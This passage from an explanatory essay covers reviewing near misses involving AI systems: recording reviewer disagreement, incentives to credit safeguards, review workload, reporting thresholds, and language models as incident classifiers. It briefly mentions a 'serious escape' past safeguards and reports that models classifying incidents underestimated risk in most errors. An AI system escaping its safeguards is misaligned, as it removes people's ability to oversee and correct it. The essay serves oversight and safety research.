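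If two reviewers still disagree after comparing evidence, the form should record both answers. A later reader learns more from a note that one reviewer thinks the maintainer would have refused anyway than from a compromise answer.

### The temptation to credit safeguards

If a finding that "a safeguard held" brings lighter follow-up than a finding of "chance", people whose work is under review have a reason to prefer it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes how companies in other industries used gaps in reporting rules. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key, even though the encryption no longer protected the data. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell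 by 13.1 per cent.

How the review treats "unknown" causes matters most here. If incidents with missing logs get the lighter follow-up, organisations benefit from not keeping logs. Treating unknown causes as chance reverses that incentive, though it leads to some unnecessary repairs. This approach won't work if the form is later used as evidence in court because, as Wei and Heim note, firms that fear litigation may deliberately document less.

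They also point out that systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, since people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. So an internal review that uses this procedure should probably stay separate from decisions about blame. Someone outside the team that built the safeguards should label them, and for a serious escape that person should come from outside the company. Outsiders should also have to cite a log entry, because they have their own bias. A newspaper or a rival may prefer the version in which only luck prevented disaster.

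### What it would cost

Near misses greatly outnumber accidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they are up to 300 times as common in healthcare, and a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm. They warn that a reporting threshold can be so low that people receive more reports than they can handle. If a company had 300 near misses a year and a full review took two working days, reviewing them all would take 600 working days, or nearly three full-time reviewers.

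Most of these events don't need a full review. If logs show that the first safeguard stopped the hazard in 270 of them, each of those needs only a line in a table, and the count of successes is also useful. Full reviews of the remaining 30 take 60 days. Someone should still check a random sample of the 270, because a faulty log would make a broken safeguard look like it worked.

A different division gained notable support at a conference of experts in London in December 2025, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. Reports would be compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses and early warnings, which would limit regulators' workload. But if severity is measured by harm done, the charity would have to report its lost records on most nights but not on the night when the engineer made her copy, even though its systems were the same.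 Requiring a report whenever a safeguard against severe harm fails would avoid this inconsistency, though regulators would first have to agree on which safeguards matter.

### Language models as incident classifiers

Language models could reduce the reviewers' work by sorting the incidents. MIT's tracker already uses them to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and the 2026 study compared eight models with the consensus of the two human reviewers on the same ten incidents. Several models agreed with that consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, including on severity, but the reviewers' agreement was low, at 0.31.

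The models did worst at assigning a risk level under the EU AI Act. Four of the eight scored below zero, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions, and with those instructions it reached the human level on all five classifications. But they had written and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. MIT plans to check this on incidents it has set aside. Across all the tests of risk levels, 57 per cent of the errors were underestimates.

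No model in the study was asked to identify what stopped the harm, which is probably harder than rating severity. Reports often state the severity but may not explain why the harm was avoided, and a model that must choose a category will choose one anyway. MIT's study required a single category for each label. A classifier for near misses needs "not stated" among its options and should quote the passage that supports any other answer, so that a person can check it. Repeating the question is a weaker check. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on 94 per cent of repeated runs, but a model can also repeat a mistake.

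It is also unknown whether language models show outcome bias when they read these reports. Researchers could test this with little effort by giving a model pairs of incident files that differ only in the ending, as Caplan and colleagues did with the anaesthetists, and checking whether its labels for the safeguards change.
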